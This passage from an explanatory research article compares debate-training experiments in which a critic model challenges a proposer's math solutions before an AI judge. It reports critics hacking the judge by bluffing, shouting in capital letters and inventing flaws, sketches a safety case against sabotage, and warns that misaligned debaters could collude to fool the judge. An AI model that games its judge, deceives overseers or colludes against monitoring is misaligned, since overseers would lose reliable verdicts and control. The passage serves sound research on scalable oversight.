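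The researchers accept some of this in their blog post. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues one side whatever the facts, and they don't mind if it lies as long as the proposer's first response gets better. However, they object to its use of capital letters and talk of catastrophic flaws. They also recognise a drawback of the remedy, since a critic with 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle mistake.

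A separate experiment shows that skill at finding mistakes is not the main obstacle. The researchers trained the critic on a fixed set of solutions, using the true answers for the reward. It learned reasonably well to tell whether a solution was right when they rewarded it for that, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or too hard to change.

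The task probably added to the difficulty. The judge has to rule on the final answer, not the reasoning, and a solution with a faulty step can still reach the right number. So a critic can expose a real error without having won, and the judge may have to solve the whole problem to be sure of the answer. In the prime-counting game, by contrast, one exposed falsehood settles the debate. The DeepMind researchers acknowledge that their set-up loses some of the advantage debate has in theory.

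### Where the results disagree

The table sets the three sets of experiments side by side.

| | Best-of-N test | Qwen runs | Gemini runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it help to optimise the critic too? | No detectable gain | Not tested | Apparently yes, in preliminary runs |
| Do rebuttals help? | On programming and puzzles, but not on Lean proofs | Not tested separately | Only with the weakened judge |
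| What happens to the judge when there is a critic? | Less hacking on programming and Lean proofs | It rejects more and more right solutions | It stays reliable for longer, given word limits |

The disagreement about the critic may come from the methods. In preliminary runs, the DeepMind researchers used a frozen critic and found that debate did no better than training without a critic, so they called joint training essential. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence from a related method. A critic named one likely fault in an output, such as a doubtful fact in a biography or a test that a program would fail, and an external validator then checked the claim, for instance against Wikipedia.

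When Wu and colleagues froze the critic, the share of its proposed tests that exposed real errors in programs fell from 42.3% to 33.9% as the other model adapted to its habits. The share stayed above 39% when the critic kept training. In the biographies, the model facing a frozen critic became more cautious. It stated 17.8 correct facts per biography, compared with 21.6 for the model facing a trained critic, though the two were about equally accurate (82.5% and 81.7% of their facts were correct).

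A proposer needs many problems to learn a frozen critic's habits, and best-of-N can't imitate that learning. The null result therefore doesn't rule out a benefit in long training runs, but direct evidence for that benefit in debate is still thin. The DeepMind researchers give few details of their preliminary runs. Bluffing is what makes a trained critic risky in debate, but the validator in the experiments by Wu and colleagues stops a critic from winning that way.

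The findings on rebuttals are more consistent. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals hardly changed the verdicts of judges reading debates between untrained models. In the Gemini runs, a rebuttal made no difference when a critique alone kept the judge reliable, but it helped when the judge was weak. Rebuttals seem most useful when the judge can't tell by itself whether the critic is bluffing, though the Lean proofs are an unexplained exception.

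The results differ most on judge hacking, which got worse under debate in the Qwen runs but became less of a problem in the Gemini runs. The DeepMind researchers attribute the difference to the difficulty of the problems. They argue that Qwen3-30B could already solve most of MATH, which is why the other team had to limit its reasoning to 768 tokens (a few hundred words). When most solutions are right, a critic has few real mistakes to report and can hardly win without inventing some.

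That is plausible, but the word limits look at least as important. The Qwen critic could write several times as much as the Gemini critic, and without its word limits the Gemini critic hacked the judge too. The Llama judge was also weaker, and the Qwen critic spoke last in the longer debates. On this reading, the two teams' results mostly agree on what an unrestrained critic does but differ on the consequences, since proposer accuracy kept rising in the Qwen runs and collapsed in the unrestricted Gemini runs. One possible reason is that when a critic wins nearly every debate, right and wrong solutions get almost the same reward, and the short Qwen runs may have ended before that happened. Nobody has yet tested this by changing one factor at a time.

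### What a safety case would require

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketched one for a developer that has trained an AI system by debate and wants to use it internally for AI research. They consider the risk of sabotage, such as faked results. In their scenario, the system works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and delivers something like a research paper, and then the developer resets the data centre. The developer would have to defend four claims.

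1. Training has brought the system close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. A system that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small, known share of cases.
3. The share of wrong answers stays small while the system is in use.
4. Errors at that rate can't add up to an unacceptable outcome.

The 2026 runs are relevant to the first claim but fall well short of establishing it. Stable results in the Gemini runs show that training had settled, but Buhl and colleagues also want evidence that the model has not avoided strategies that would have won, and they say nobody yet knows how to get robust guarantees of this. They suggest, among other things, freezing the proposer and continuing to train the critic. If the proposer's reward hardly falls, the proposer was probably playing near its best. The Gemini runs include only a mild version of this test, with critics from slightly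 later in the same run. Removing the word limit would be a harsher test, and the preliminary runs suggest that the proposer would fail it. A developer could reply that the limit is part of the game, but would then have to show that the limited game still rewards correct answers.

The results clearly fall short of the second claim. Even at its peak, the proposer trained by debate got about a quarter of the problems wrong. Many of these errors must reflect a lack of ability, since training on true answers still left 22.7% wrong. But Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, so those errors count too. They would also need a debate protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments, and judges without serious systematic errors. None of the training runs tested such a protocol, and the critics' success with capital letters suggests that the judges may have such errors.

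For the third claim, Buhl and colleagues rely on the developer continuing to train the model on debates while the system is in use. This only works if the judge doesn't become less accurate over long training, so the steady accuracy in the Gemini runs is more relevant to a safety case than the higher peak. Without a critic, the same plan would make the system less accurate the longer it ran.

The fourth claim depends on the setting. If a system takes 10,000 actions before each reset and 1% of them are bad, it can take about 100 bad actions, and Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about each. The argument then holds only if successful sabotage needs clearly more than 100 bad actions. It fails if a few actions can do great harm, or if copies of the system can coordinate across resets. The argument also assumes that the debaters genuinely compete. The DeepMind researchers warn that already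 misaligned models could collude to fool the judge, and they hope to start training before a model has any tendency to collude.

Buhl and colleagues concluded in 2025 that their argument was "not strong with current techniques". The 2026 runs strengthen the evidence for one part of it, the claim that an opponent can slow the decline of a fixed judge, but they do not close the larger gaps.

No developer appears to have said publicly that it trains its released models by debate. Google DeepMind presents its runs as research, and its next goals are to try tasks without checkable answers and to reduce hacking in later speeches. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, wrote that the company's AGI safety team now focuses more on "landing things in production", but they were describing the team's work in general. The Gemini researchers do expect developers to use current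 models as judges when they train the next generation, and their experiment was meant to imitate this.
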